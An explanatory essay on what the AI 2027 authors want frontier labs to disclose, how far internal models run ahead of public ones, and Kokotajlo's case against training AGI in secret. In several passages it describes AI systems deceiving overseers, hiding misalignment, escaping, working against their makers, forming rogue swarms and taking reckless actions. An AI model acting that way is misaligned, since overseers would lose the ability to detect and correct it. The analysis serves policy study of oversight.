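# What the AI 2027 authors want AI companies to disclose, and how far the law requires it

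## The AI 2027 authors and what they ask AI companies to disclose

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab can use a new model itself, for example to write code or run experiments, before it sells access, and it may decide never to sell access. Using a model inside the company that built it is called internal deployment.

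AI companies publish two main kinds of document about the dangers of their models. A safety framework names dangerous levels of ability in advance, called capability thresholds (for instance, the ability to give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon), and commits the company to certain steps once a model reaches one. A system card reports the tests the company ran on a particular model. Outsiders may learn little from either about an unreleased model, because the framework is a general policy and the system card normally comes out with the release.

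The AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit, wants AI labs to tell the public what their unreleased models can do and why the labs think those models are safe. Its head, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI, where his job included forecasting the future of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) said he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely about the industry and its direction.

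### The scenario

The project is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast written as a story and published on 3 April 2025. It narrates the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month and has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people have read it, including US Vice President Vance. Kokotajlo wrote the content with Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the top of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; and Romeo Dean, then a student at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it readable. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people.

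The main character of AI 2027 is OpenBrain, an invented American company whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. OpenBrain bets on automating AI research, which means using AI systems to design and train better ones. AI 2027 tracks the resulting speedup with a multiplier. At a multiplier of three, a week's work with AI help yields as much progress in training methods as three weeks without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches three in January 2027, with a model called Agent-2. The "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. It does the job of the best human programmer in AI research, but faster, and cheaply enough to run in many copies. A system with the same advantage over humans in every cognitive task of AI research follows in August. By September the multiplier is about 50, and only a shortage of computing power for experiments keeps it from going higher. In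 the race ending, a system vastly better than the best human researcher arrives in November, and artificial superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task, arrives in December.

Hardly anyone outside the company can follow this as it happens. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2, partly because the model might be able to escape and copy itself, and partly because the company prefers to use it for research. Only the immediate team, the leadership and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and the Chinese spies who have been inside OpenBrain for years know its full abilities. OpenBrain doesn't show it to Britain's AI safety institute, despite an agreement to share models before deployment, because the company defines deployment as external deployment. In May, new security-clearance rules push out some employees who sympathise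 with AI safety, because of fears that they might talk. In July, the company announces that it has achieved AGI (in Kokotajlo's definition, an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task) and releases a smaller, weaker version of its best model, which outside evaluators have had for one week. The public first hears of the much stronger Agent-4 in October, when a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* an internal memo containing evidence that Agent-4 is working against its makers. By then, OpenBrain has been running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which also handles the company's cybersecurity.

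AI 2027 is useful for showing where secrecy could cause harm, but it is weak evidence that secrecy is harmful. Kokotajlo already thought labs disclosed too little, as his article from the previous October shows, and a story can always be written so that secrecy turns out badly. The British episode is the most instructive example because it requires no exotic technology, only a definition in an agreement. Any duty that begins at "deployment", defined as public release, misses the entire period in which Agent-2 changes the course of events.

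### When the authors expect it

The title has misled people. When they published, the authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians (the dates by which they thought it as likely as not) were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. In July 2025 the team changed its forecasting model, which made the median a year and a half later, but they still considered 2027 a serious possibility.

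Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that he guessed there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole AI research process, not just the coding, by the end of 2028. The closest milestone in *AI 2027* is the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives in August 2027, so his middle estimate is now a little over a year later than in the scenario. He gave the figure as his own and said his team thought it "could happen any year now". In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's second large scenario, six authors say that companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years. According to the project's announcement, the world in that scenario was heading for superintelligence in 2030 until governments stepped in.

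These are all short timelines, the usual name for the view that AGI will probably arrive within a few years. In a scenario he wrote in August 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted models that reason step by step in text, sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though by the project's own account the scenario also got many things wrong. For disclosure policy, the exact year matters less than whether AGI is years or decades away. If the range is even roughly right, a law that takes three years to draft and two more to phase in could take full effect after the events it was meant to make public.

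### From four measures to Plan A

The first proposals came half a year before *AI 2027*, after Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a contested bill to regulate the developers of the largest AI models, in late September 2024. Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at the Mercatus Center, still disagreed about the bill, but found in private conversation that they agreed on much else. They set out proposals both could support in TIME's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024).

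They asked for four things. A lab should tell the public when it first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as defined by the lab's own safety plan. It should publish its model specification, which states how a model is meant to behave and which principles the company trains it to follow. It should publish its safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system will not cause a catastrophe. Employees who report extreme risks or violations of the law should have legal protection, with the whistleblower clauses of the vetoed bill as a starting point. Each measure could be a law or a voluntary promise.

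The proposal's limits help explain why two opponents could sign it. None of the four measures gives a regulator the power to stop a model, and Ball and Kokotajlo explicitly ruled out regulatory approval of safety cases. A lab would have to report that a model had acquired a capability, but not how. They recommended transparency partly on these grounds, arguing that it had less downside than other regulation and a better chance of wide support. They also appealed to democracy, since the labs themselves had said that AI policy should come out of public deliberation, and the public cannot deliberate about systems it has never heard of.

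In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo followed it with an essay titled "Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical". He worried that a handful of people would judge whether such a system was safe and would control what it did. The AI Futures Project's list of its 2025 posts includes several on policy from the months that followed. "Make The Prompt Public" deals with the standing instructions that companies give their models. Another post calls the European Union's Code of Practice for AI developers "surprisingly thoughtful", and "Early US policy priorities for AGI" came out towards the end of the year. "Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy" suggests testing a policy proposal by trying to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. The team thinks that most proposals in the field fail this test.

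*AI 2040: Plan A*, of July 2026, is the team's attempt to pass its own test. Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. The earlier scenario was a forecast, but the AI Futures Project calls this one "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, hold off superintelligence until 2040 and make nearly all AI research public, while the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it) stay secret. Labs must also publish the details of how they obtained a capability, which Ball and Kokotajlo were willing in 2024 to let them keep secret. The authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 percent, according to Timewell (2026), a company that has published a commentary on the scenario for business executives.

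Plan A also comes with a more modest "incremental AI policy wishlist" of measures to adopt soon. One of its transparency items is a limit on the internal-public gap, the difference between a lab's best internal model and the best model the public can use. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes most of the plan, including its lack of decision procedures and the surveillance it would make possible, but welcomes the attempt to narrow the gap between what employees of Anthropic or OpenAI can use and what everyone else can. The critic hopes that people would then understand AI better and share more widely in its benefits. The critic also welcomes giving outsiders the means to understand how companies train their models, but is less sure about the way Plan A would do it.

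Timewell also reports that the team published tentative proposals for domestic regulation in August 2026 and a one-page policy summary in September. Kokotajlo spoke to senators at the end of that month, after a swarm of about a thousand AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He told them that there had been several such rogue swarms and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal infrastructure. Yet METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was allowed to investigate only one of the incidents and had six days on the premises. Kokotajlo recommended much better transparency. He also recommended that the labs use far less of their computing power for AI research, perhaps 10% instead of the roughly half that recent estimates suggest.

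### The six demands

Taken together, the proposals come to six demands on a frontier lab.

1. Capability reports: the lab informs the public when it first observes that a model, released or not, has reached a novel and major capability as measured by its own safety plan (the TIME article of 2024).
2. Public safety cases: the lab publishes, with redactions where necessary, its argument that its models, internal ones included, will not cause a catastrophe (the same article).
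3. Outside access to unreleased models: independent experts get to examine what the lab is building and what has gone wrong with it, a demand that Kokotajlo's 2026 testimony makes for investigators of incidents and that Plan A extends to the public at large.
4. Published specifications: the lab publishes the goals and principles that it trains its models to follow (the 2024 article).
5. Protection for staff who speak: employees can report violations of the law or extreme risks without suffering for it (the 2024 article, building on SB 1047).
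6. A limit on the internal-public gap: the lab may not let its best internal model run too far ahead of what the public can use (the wishlist in *AI 2040*).

Some of the list asks for little that is new. When Ball and Kokotajlo wrote, Anthropic had already published the constitution it uses to train its models and OpenAI its model specification, so the fourth demand mostly asks all labs to do what some already did. Outside access is the least settled of the six, because it could mean anything from a team of investigators on the premises for six days to a public that can follow the research as it happens. The limit on the gap is not strictly a disclosure rule, because it would oblige a lab either to release models sooner or to hold back its own use of them. A lab could meet the other demands by publishing documents, giving outsiders access and not retaliating against whistleblowers. Ball signed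 on only to the four measures of 2024, so the claim to support from both sides of the SB 1047 fight covers only those.

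## How far internal models run ahead of public ones

People who talk about "the gap" between internal and public models may mean any of three things:

- The announcement gap is the time from the day a capability first exists inside a lab to the day the lab tells the public about it.
- The release gap is the time from a model's first internal use to the day the public can use it.
- The ability gap is the difference, on a given day, between what a lab's best internal model can do and what the best public model can do.

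A lab can close one of these gaps and leave the others open. If it publishes a long report on a model but keeps the model for itself, the announcement gap is gone, but the public still can't use anything better than before. A lab can also release a model on the day it finishes training and still keep an ability gap, because its staff may run the same model with more computing power or fewer restrictions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from the evaluation company Apollo Research, points out that an internal system may differ from its public counterpart in its safeguards, tools and permissions.

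The best public model may also come from a rival. If it is as good as the model a lab is holding back, the public loses little.

The most quoted estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, in which Kokotajlo guessed in April 2025 that the public typically heard of a frontier capability about 3 to 9 months after it first existed. He gave no examples. *AI 2027* uses the same range, but for OpenBrain's lead over its rivals.

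Kokotajlo also predicted that the leaders of an AGI project would keep it secret for longer than that, because they would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and a government that might shut them down. He expected secrecy to get easier too, as labs tightened security and needed fewer people for the research. He acknowledged that he could be wrong if training an AGI required constant learning from millions of customers, since the company could then hardly hide it.

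### What the dated cases show

Labs rarely publish the date when staff began using a model. The best-documented exception is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic decided not to release for general sale. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model showed signs of unusual ability during training, and the company was worried enough to hold, for the first time, a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic published the system card and gave the model to a small group of partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

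The public got a model of the same class on 9 June, when Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safeguards that blocked high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a few trusted partners could use it.

A second dated case comes from mathematics. On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which contestants had sat on 15 and 16 July. The company said it did not plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months.

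| Case | From | To | Length | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | 16 July 2025, last contest paper | 19 July 2025, announcement | 3 days | Announcement |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | Public release of similar ability | "Several months", as OpenAI then planned | Release |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026, internal use | 7 April 2026, system card | 42 days | Announcement (a minimum) |
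| Mythos-class models | 24 February 2026, internal use | 9 June 2026, Fable 5 on general release | 105 days | Release |
| Mythos Preview against Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best | 7 April 2026 | Same day | None | Ability: a "striking leap" on many benchmarks |

Both measured announcement gaps are shorter than three months. They count against Kokotajlo's guess, but less than they seem to, because he counts from when a capability first exists, and a model can acquire a capability in training weeks before staff can use it. Mythos Preview would fit the bottom of his range if its new abilities existed by about 7 January, seven weeks before internal use began, and the dates don't rule that out. The olympiad is an even weaker test, because a contest dates one achievement without showing how long the model had been capable of it.

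The table is also selective, because it includes only models that labs have disclosed. It would miss a capability that a lab had kept quiet for a year. It also leans towards good news, since a company has much more reason to announce an olympiad medal within days than to announce that its model has become very good at automating the company's own research. Stix and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the field by 96 experts, which found that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". A fair reading is that gaps of six weeks to announcement and three and a half months to release have occurred at a leading lab, but that nobody outside the labs knows whether they are typical.

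The Mythos dates also show how much the result depends on which gap is measured. The announcement gap closed on 7 April, when anyone could read about the model's abilities, but the ability gap stayed open for another nine weeks and closed only partly in June. Fable 5 gave the public the general intelligence of a Mythos-class model, but its safeguards blocked high-risk hacking work, and hacking ability was the main reason Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview.

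### How much ability fits into a gap

The significance of a lead measured in months depends on how fast models improve. One measure of their capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The calculations below assume that the best score on it rises by about 14 points a year.

The conversions from time to points are the author's own. At 14 points a year, a lab whose internal models ran 3 to 9 months ahead of the public ones would be 3.5 to 10.5 points ahead. The 105 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5 come to about 4 points.

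A lab's progress comes in jumps rather than at the steady rate this assumes. Anthropic reports that the gains of Mythos Preview were above the previous trend. While a lab has such a model but hasn't released it, its internal models are further ahead of its public ones than an estimate based on the release delay would put them. Between jumps, the gap may be close to zero.

A steeper trend would change the calculations much more, and the AI 2027 authors expect one once AI does the research. Their research multiplier applies only to algorithms, meaning training methods. The AI Futures Project attributes about half of ordinary AI progress to better algorithms and the other half to more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed. With a research multiplier of *m*, overall progress therefore runs at about (*m* + 1)/2 times its normal pace, so a multiplier of 10 makes it only about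 5.5 times as fast.

If the best public model is always as good as the lab's internal model was six months earlier, the gap in ability equals the progress the lab makes in six months. The next table is also the author's own arithmetic, using the multipliers that OpenBrain reaches in January 2027 (3) and June 2027 (10).

| Research multiplier | Algorithmic progress in six months, at the ordinary pace | Overall progress in six months, at the ordinary pace | Index points, at 14 per ordinary year |
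|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speedup) | 6 months | 6 months | 7 |
| 3 | 18 months | 12 months | 14 |
| 10 | 60 months | 33 months | 38.5 |

(The AI Futures Project rounds the overall speedup in the last row down to 5, which would make it 30 months and 35 points.)

The delay is six months in every row, but the progress the public hasn't seen grows from half a year's worth to nearly three years' worth. To hold the ability gap at six months of ordinary progress, a lab with a multiplier of 3 would have to release within three months, and one with a multiplier of 10 within about 33 days. Mythos Preview was in use for 42 days before the public heard of it, and at a multiplier of 10 even that period would contain more than seven months of ordinary progress. A limit written in months would therefore allow a larger gap as the multiplier rose, just when the limit began to matter.

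There are good reasons not to take the bottom row as a forecast. The AI Futures Project stresses that the multiplier is a relative speed and that research has diminishing returns, so a lab working a hundred times faster would also use up the easy improvements a hundred times faster, and its progress would then level off. AI 2027 also says that events after 2026 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster than in its scenario.

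The size of today's multiplier is also uncertain. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Mythos Preview did not reach its threshold for automated research, which is compressing two years of progress into one. By the formula above, that threshold corresponds to a research multiplier of 3, the middle row of the table. According to passages collected in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a forum post, the company interviewed the people behind the advance and confirmed that they had made it without significant help from AI. Staff had claimed early on that the model was delivering large research wins, but closer examination did not support those claims. Anthropic also acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive, and that it was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier model.

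Outsiders are no more certain. The AI Futures Project has said that it badly wants better estimates of the speedup. It said its figure for early 2025 was too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools made programmers slower. By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter stating that the companies were close to fully automating AI research. IFP, a Washington think tank, examined that claim in August and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but much less understanding of how much automation would accelerate capabilities. Legislators can therefore reasonably plan for the middle row, but a law should at least still work if the bottom row turns out to be right.

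### Competition, which works in both directions

One objection to this is that competition pushes AI companies to release their best models quickly. A company that holds back its best model loses customers to rivals that release theirs, and the rivals are close behind. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the leading American companies were only about 0 to 2 months apart, compared with 3 to 9 months in the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI 2040* makes the same correction and does not expect the winner of the race to have much of a lead.

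The grading also prompted an exchange about companies' lead over the public, as distinct from their lead over rivals. A reader commented that AI 2027 had led him to expect a company to keep a model like Agent-1 to itself for at least four months, but that consumers now seemed to get the best coding agents after about one month. He pointed out that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 only two months and twelve days after Opus 4.5, and admitted that he was partly speculating. The post's author agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it.

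The AI 2027 team conceded the one-month figure early in 2026. The gap for Mythos was then three and a half months, close to what the reader had originally expected, so one month already looks too low for at least one important model. The one-month figure still probably describes ordinary releases better than 3 to 9 months does.

It is unclear whether competition will continue to keep the gap short, and Stix and colleagues argue that it could lengthen the gap instead. AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour a lab has, so a model that can do their work helps the leader pull further ahead. Selling access to such a model takes computing power away from research and lets rivals examine the model. Stix and colleagues therefore expect that companies may gradually reduce external releases, and that some of the most capable systems may only ever be used inside the company that built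 them.

Both effects appear in AI 2027. OpenBrain releases a smaller, weaker model in July 2027 because its rivals have just released models that approach the automated coder it had in January. It keeps the full model for research. Close rivals protect the public only while at least one of them keeps selling its best model. If automated research becomes worth more than sales, they could all stop at about the same time.

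### What a limit would require

This worry is behind the last of the six demands, which is to limit how far internal models can exceed public ones in ability. In the Plan A story, an AI Transparency Act of 2027 imposes such a limit and a duty to report model specifications.

A limit on the gap between internal and public models would need a unit. A limit in months would be easy to check, since a lab either has or hasn't released a model by a given date, but as the table above shows, the same number of months would represent a larger gap in capability as research sped up. A limit in index points, or in scores on particular tests, would keep its meaning, but it would depend on the lab testing its internal models honestly and reporting the scores, which is the subject of another of the six demands. It would also have to cover the tools and permissions that staff have, or a lab could comply by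 releasing a model while keeping better tools and permissions for its own staff.

Mythos Preview is the hard case for any version of the limit. Anthropic found that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. It withheld the model largely for that reason, though its own safety policy did not require it to. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in about a month of tests, and that 99 percent of them still needed attention. Restricted access gave defenders a chance to patch their software before attackers had anything similar. A law that allowed two months from first internal use to public release would have required Anthropic to release the model by 24 April, with most of those flaws still unpatched.

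A sensible limit cannot require that, so it has to give a lab other ways to comply. One is to release the model with its dangerous abilities blocked, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This gives the public most of the benefit, but only once the safeguards are ready, which took Anthropic nine weeks from the system card. Another is to give more trusted people access. The partners given access in April 2026 could use Mythos Preview only for cybersecurity, which helped to protect software but did not show anyone how good the model was at AI research. Kokotajlo's 2025 essay described much wider access, with at least ten thousand outside researchers using every model that a company still ran internally, under heavy monitoring.

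The remaining way to narrow the gap is for the lab to slow down its own use of the model. This gives attackers nothing, but it hurts the company most. Anthropic did the opposite with a model it kept from the public. In a passage quoted in the forum post *claude mythos preview system card*, the company explains that it had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less frequent human involvement than earlier models, because it seemed so reliable. The company also reports that on rare occasions the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task.

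Companies can also use safety as an excuse to withhold a model. In AI 2027, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 both for safety and to keep it for research, and an outsider could not tell the two motives apart. A regulator could make the excuse less useful by letting companies withhold only the dangerous ability, only until they build safeguards, and by limiting internal use for AI research in the meantime. Anthropic's two versions of one model suggest that withholding only the dangerous ability is practical, at least for hacking and biology.

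The authors may not want companies to release AI research capabilities earlier. In the Plan A scenario, the international body that oversees AI decides that publicly released models "should be bad at AI research". If the public does not get that ability, the only way to keep the labs from getting far ahead in it is to restrict how much they use it themselves.

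## The argument against building AGI in secret

Kokotajlo kept his essay against building AGI in secret in draft for about a year before the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025. The essay is a series of predictions with long footnotes, and its argument can be reduced to six premises.

1. There is a good chance that some company will train AGI this decade.
2. By default, the company will keep the system secret for some months.
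3. During those months a few dozen people will check whether the system is aligned (whether it has the goals it is supposed to have), and a handful of executives and officials will decide what to do about their warnings.
4. Such a group is likely to miss a failure that the system itself hides.
5. Even if the system is aligned, the group will hold unprecedented power.
6. Disclosure reduces both dangers at a tolerable cost.

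The first five premises describe a danger, and the sixth presents openness as the remedy. Kokotajlo used to reject that remedy because he thought it would make the race to AGI worse.

### Some months of secrecy

Kokotajlo supports the claim about this decade with trends. Technology has sped up economic growth many times before, and forecasts based on the growth of computing power have done fairly well. The premise is only that there is a good chance of AGI this decade, so someone who accepts these trends but expects AGI in 2045 need not reject it. Even a one-in-five chance would justify preparing if the other premises hold.

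He expects leaders to prolong the secrecy because they fear the public, their rivals and the government. He also expects fewer people to be in a position to talk than in earlier secret projects. He mentions two that leaked, Google's censored search engine for China (Dragonfly) and its work on drone footage for the Pentagon (Maven).

A commenter called Tenoke, replying to the AI Futures Project's essay, doubted that labs would have much to hide. He argued that progress is almost predictable and that everyone knows the labs next have to handle longer tasks, improve memory and reduce hallucinations. If he heard that a lab was several months ahead and nearing AGI, he would guess that it was ahead on those. Another commenter thought that investors and people in the industry basically know what is happening, but that without credible sources everyone else can dismiss it as hype. That seems right,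 and it supports a weaker version of the premise, in which outsiders can make a good guess about what is happening but a legislature can't do much with one.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that a company couldn't build AGI in secret if the AGI had to learn from millions of customers. He thinks secrecy will be feasible if AGI comes within a few years, but says it would be great if he were wrong.

### Who checks and who decides

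Kokotajlo expects the company's leaders to tell the White House about the secret project, even if they are plotting against everyone else. If they hid it from the president and an employee blew the whistle, he might feel threatened and shut the project down. If they had already told him that the technology is dangerous and that they need his help to keep it from China, he would see the whistleblower as a traitor. He could also help suppress or discredit the leak, and Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of the government could stop the project without him.

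In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, Kokotajlo added that a president on the company's side might waive red tape and slow its competitors. Congress and the courts would not be kept informed.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's essay thought that a lab might now prefer to hide the system from the administration and risk discovery, because an administration that knew about it might threaten the lab to get access for its own purposes. If the reader is right, the prediction is wrong about the White House, but the worry about a tiny group remains because even fewer people would know about the system.

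This group would have to decide much more than whether the system works. Kokotajlo's many examples include whether the system should always be honest, and whose side it should take if the government and the company's leaders fall out. Another is whether the company should spend a lot of time and money retraining the system in a way that might make its thoughts easier to monitor, when the system is probably fine already.

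Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, put to Kokotajlo a version of the argument that a small group of specialists should answer such questions. He imagined a regulator that heavily punishes any lab whose model says it wants to do something bad. The lab would train the model not to say so, and the model might do it anyway. Kokotajlo agreed that this could happen and summed up the problem as "the government lacks the expertise and the companies lack the right incentives". He therefore wants many more people outside government and the companies to review the work, rather than a regulator to direct it.

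Kokotajlo's own historical example is awkward for his argument. Some physicists on the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, worried that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Working in a small group and in secret, they did the calculations, argued for a bit and correctly concluded that the test was safe. Kokotajlo answers that an AGI project will have "fewer calculations and more speculation". He points out that SpaceX's Starship still blows up, even though its engineers have well-understood laws of physics and decades of measurements. Nobody has comparable laws that connect how a company trains a model with the goals the model ends up with. This is a good answer, because a few people can settle a question when there is a theory strong enough to check their work against, and alignment has no such theory.

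Officials would also struggle to get independent advice. The *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the team's 2026 scenario, points out that the only experts with the latest information would work for the companies the officials were supposed to regulate.

### Failures that hide themselves

Kokotajlo distinguishes ordinary alignment failures, which a company can find and fix, from those that lead the system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. A single failure of the second kind could be catastrophic, because the system would by then be more capable than its overseers and have wide-ranging permissions and access. He expects hurried, largely automated development to produce at least a few such failures.

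He concludes that the most likely outcome is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned. His odds are hard to use because the essay defines five types of misalignment plus a fully aligned system, but gives percentages for types numbered 0 to 6, and these add up to 95.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo's co-author Scott Alexander put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, compared with Kokotajlo's 70%. Alexander wasn't convinced that something like "alignment by default" was impossible, because companies train their systems both to succeed at tasks and not to seek power, and that mixture might produce aligned systems. He also thought AI systems might help solve alignment before people lost control of them, though he had no idea which would come first.

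Patel objected that models have become more reliable as they have become smarter. Alexander agreed that this is true of failures in which a model is too stupid to understand its training, but he expected another kind of failure to get worse. If raters reward answers with plenty of sources and never check whether the sources exist, they train the model to invent sources, and making the model smarter doesn't correct that.

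So Kokotajlo has shown that a small group could easily miss a hidden failure, but not that such a failure is likely. The weaker claim may be enough for disclosure policy, because even Alexander's 20% is a very large risk to leave to a few dozen people with strong motives to believe that everything is fine. One commenter on the essay added that a system with something to hide would favour secrecy, and could influence the few people who knew about it to keep it secret.

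More reviewers do not guarantee detection, because a system that can deceive its makers might also deceive outsiders, especially if they can only read about it.

### If the system is aligned

If the system does exactly what its makers want, Kokotajlo hopes they would hand power back to others democratically, but they could instead use it to take over the US government and later the world. In a less dramatic scenario he describes, the leaders fear that giving up power may put them on trial for reckless decisions they made along the way, so they ask their AIs how to avoid that.

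Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought that disclosure would not change this, because somebody has to choose a superintelligence's goals and whoever does so has the power. If the developers tell the president, the power passes to the president. If they go public and try to set up a democratic process, either the government takes over the process or the resulting goals are close to random, because no known method faithfully combines the preferences of a whole population. Ruthenis saw only three possibilities: trust a small group, leave the choice to an unstable process, or stop building superintelligence.

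Kokotajlo concedes part of this in his essay. Even with the disclosures he wants, the same few people would make the decisions, though they would hear from many more people first. He replies to the rest that a secret takeover is harder when society knows what is going on. On the podcast he said that ideally the legislature would have substantial power over the principles that companies train into their models. Ruthenis is right that disclosure isn't a method of sharing power, but it is a precondition, because Congress can't exercise that power over a system it has never heard of.

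The *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives a fuller answer but requires much more openness than the 2025 essay did. If every company can see the best algorithms, several companies in several countries can stay close to the leader in capability, and a company that trains a secret loyalty into its model leaves a record that others can find.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

People who worried about AI safety traditionally favoured secrecy. They hoped that a responsible company would reach AGI first, stop, and use its lead to make the system safe. Publishing research would shorten that lead and help less responsible developers. Kokotajlo believed this too, and feared that openness would produce an intense race, won by someone who cut corners on safety or used AGI to seize power.

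He gave up this view partly because he no longer trusted anyone to use the lead for safety. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that even a company three or six months ahead of its rivals would probably just carry on as before. Many people at the companies already think the models are basically fine, and many of the rest expect to work things out as they go along. If nobody will use the lead for safety, there is much less reason to protect it.

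He also used to think that announcing a milestone would make rivals speed up, but now thinks they will race "pretty much as hard as they can regardless". The Chinese government in particular would learn the facts by spying, whatever the American public knew. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast on AI, that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal even the weights of a leading American model, because industrial espionage goes on all the time.

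Finally, he had thought of openness too simply, as a choice between publishing everything, weights included, and publishing nothing. He now wants the public to know what the systems can do and to be able to criticise the people in charge, but he wants the weights kept from terrorists. He also asks chief executives to promise not to train AGI in secret, even if they doubt that anyone could. He says he is not confident in the argument, and even less confident in any particular policy.

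The weakest point in the new position is the claim that rivals are already going as fast as they can. A company's speed depends on how much money it can raise and whether it knows which methods work, and news from the leader could help rivals with both.

### Hidden from Congress, known to Moscow

Kokotajlo supports his claim about China with the example of the Manhattan Project. He says the project was kept secret from Congress, partly for fear that Congress would cut off its funding, but the Soviet Union found out anyway.

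The historical record largely supports the part about Congress. At the end of 1942 Vannevar Bush, who led American wartime research, told President Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein (2011) quotes the letter in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* and adds that Bush particularly feared that no committee would believe the bomb was more than science fiction. Fear of losing the money was therefore a motive for secrecy, along with fear that members would talk. In 1944 Congress approved $800 million for the project under the heading "expediting production". The reporter Catie Edmondson, in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, says that only seven or eight members knew what the money was for.

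Many others knew that something was going on, because the project employed about 120,000 people and members of Congress heard about it from their constituents. *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) describes how Patterson, as under secretary, handled their questions. He had told a House subcommittee in closed session that the project had cost $1.2 billion, and had declined to answer several other questions. The War Department had refused to let a committee under Senator Harry Truman visit the plant at Pasco, Washington. Albert Engel, a congressman who looked for wasteful spending, was now threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson proposed to show him rough figures for land, housing and roads, and believed this would satisfy him "for the time being".

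Congress knew how big the project was but mostly didn't know what it was for. This makes it a better parallel with AI than if Congress had known nothing, because anyone can see the data centres going up, but few people can tell what the companies are running inside them.

Moscow knew about the Manhattan Project, and Stalin is said to have heard of it long before American officials briefed Truman on it, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). The Americans didn't realize how badly their security had failed. They opened more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), but caught no spies at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb (Wellerstein, *Why spy?*, 2015). The project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had stopped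 any substantial loss of information (Aftergood, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, 2014). An AI company that is confident it has kept a secret from China could be mistaken in the same way.

But disclosure might still have sped up the Soviet program. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), drawing on the historian David Holloway, reports that Soviet leaders were well informed about the Manhattan Project and still felt no urgency to speed up their own, even when the first American test was close. A KGB officer blamed the doubts of Lavrentiy Beria, one of those leaders. An official announcement with demonstrations is much harder to doubt than spies' reports, so it might move a government that had known the facts for years. Kokotajlo could reply that China, unlike the Soviet Union of early 1945, is already racing. That may be true, but then the argument rests on the state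 of the present race, and the Manhattan Project adds little to it.

The technical secrets were also worth stealing. By some estimates, the spies saved Soviet scientists about two years, according to FAS. Kokotajlo's 2025 proposals are safer in this respect, because they would have companies publish what a system can do and why they think it is safe, but not how to build it. The US government drew a similar line when it put the Smyth Report, its own account of the bomb project, on public sale. Arms Control Wonk (2011), a blog on nuclear weapons, calls the report part history and part elementary physics text. Foreign readers interested in the bomb studied it closely, so even a general account had some value to rivals.

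### Whether disclosure feeds the race

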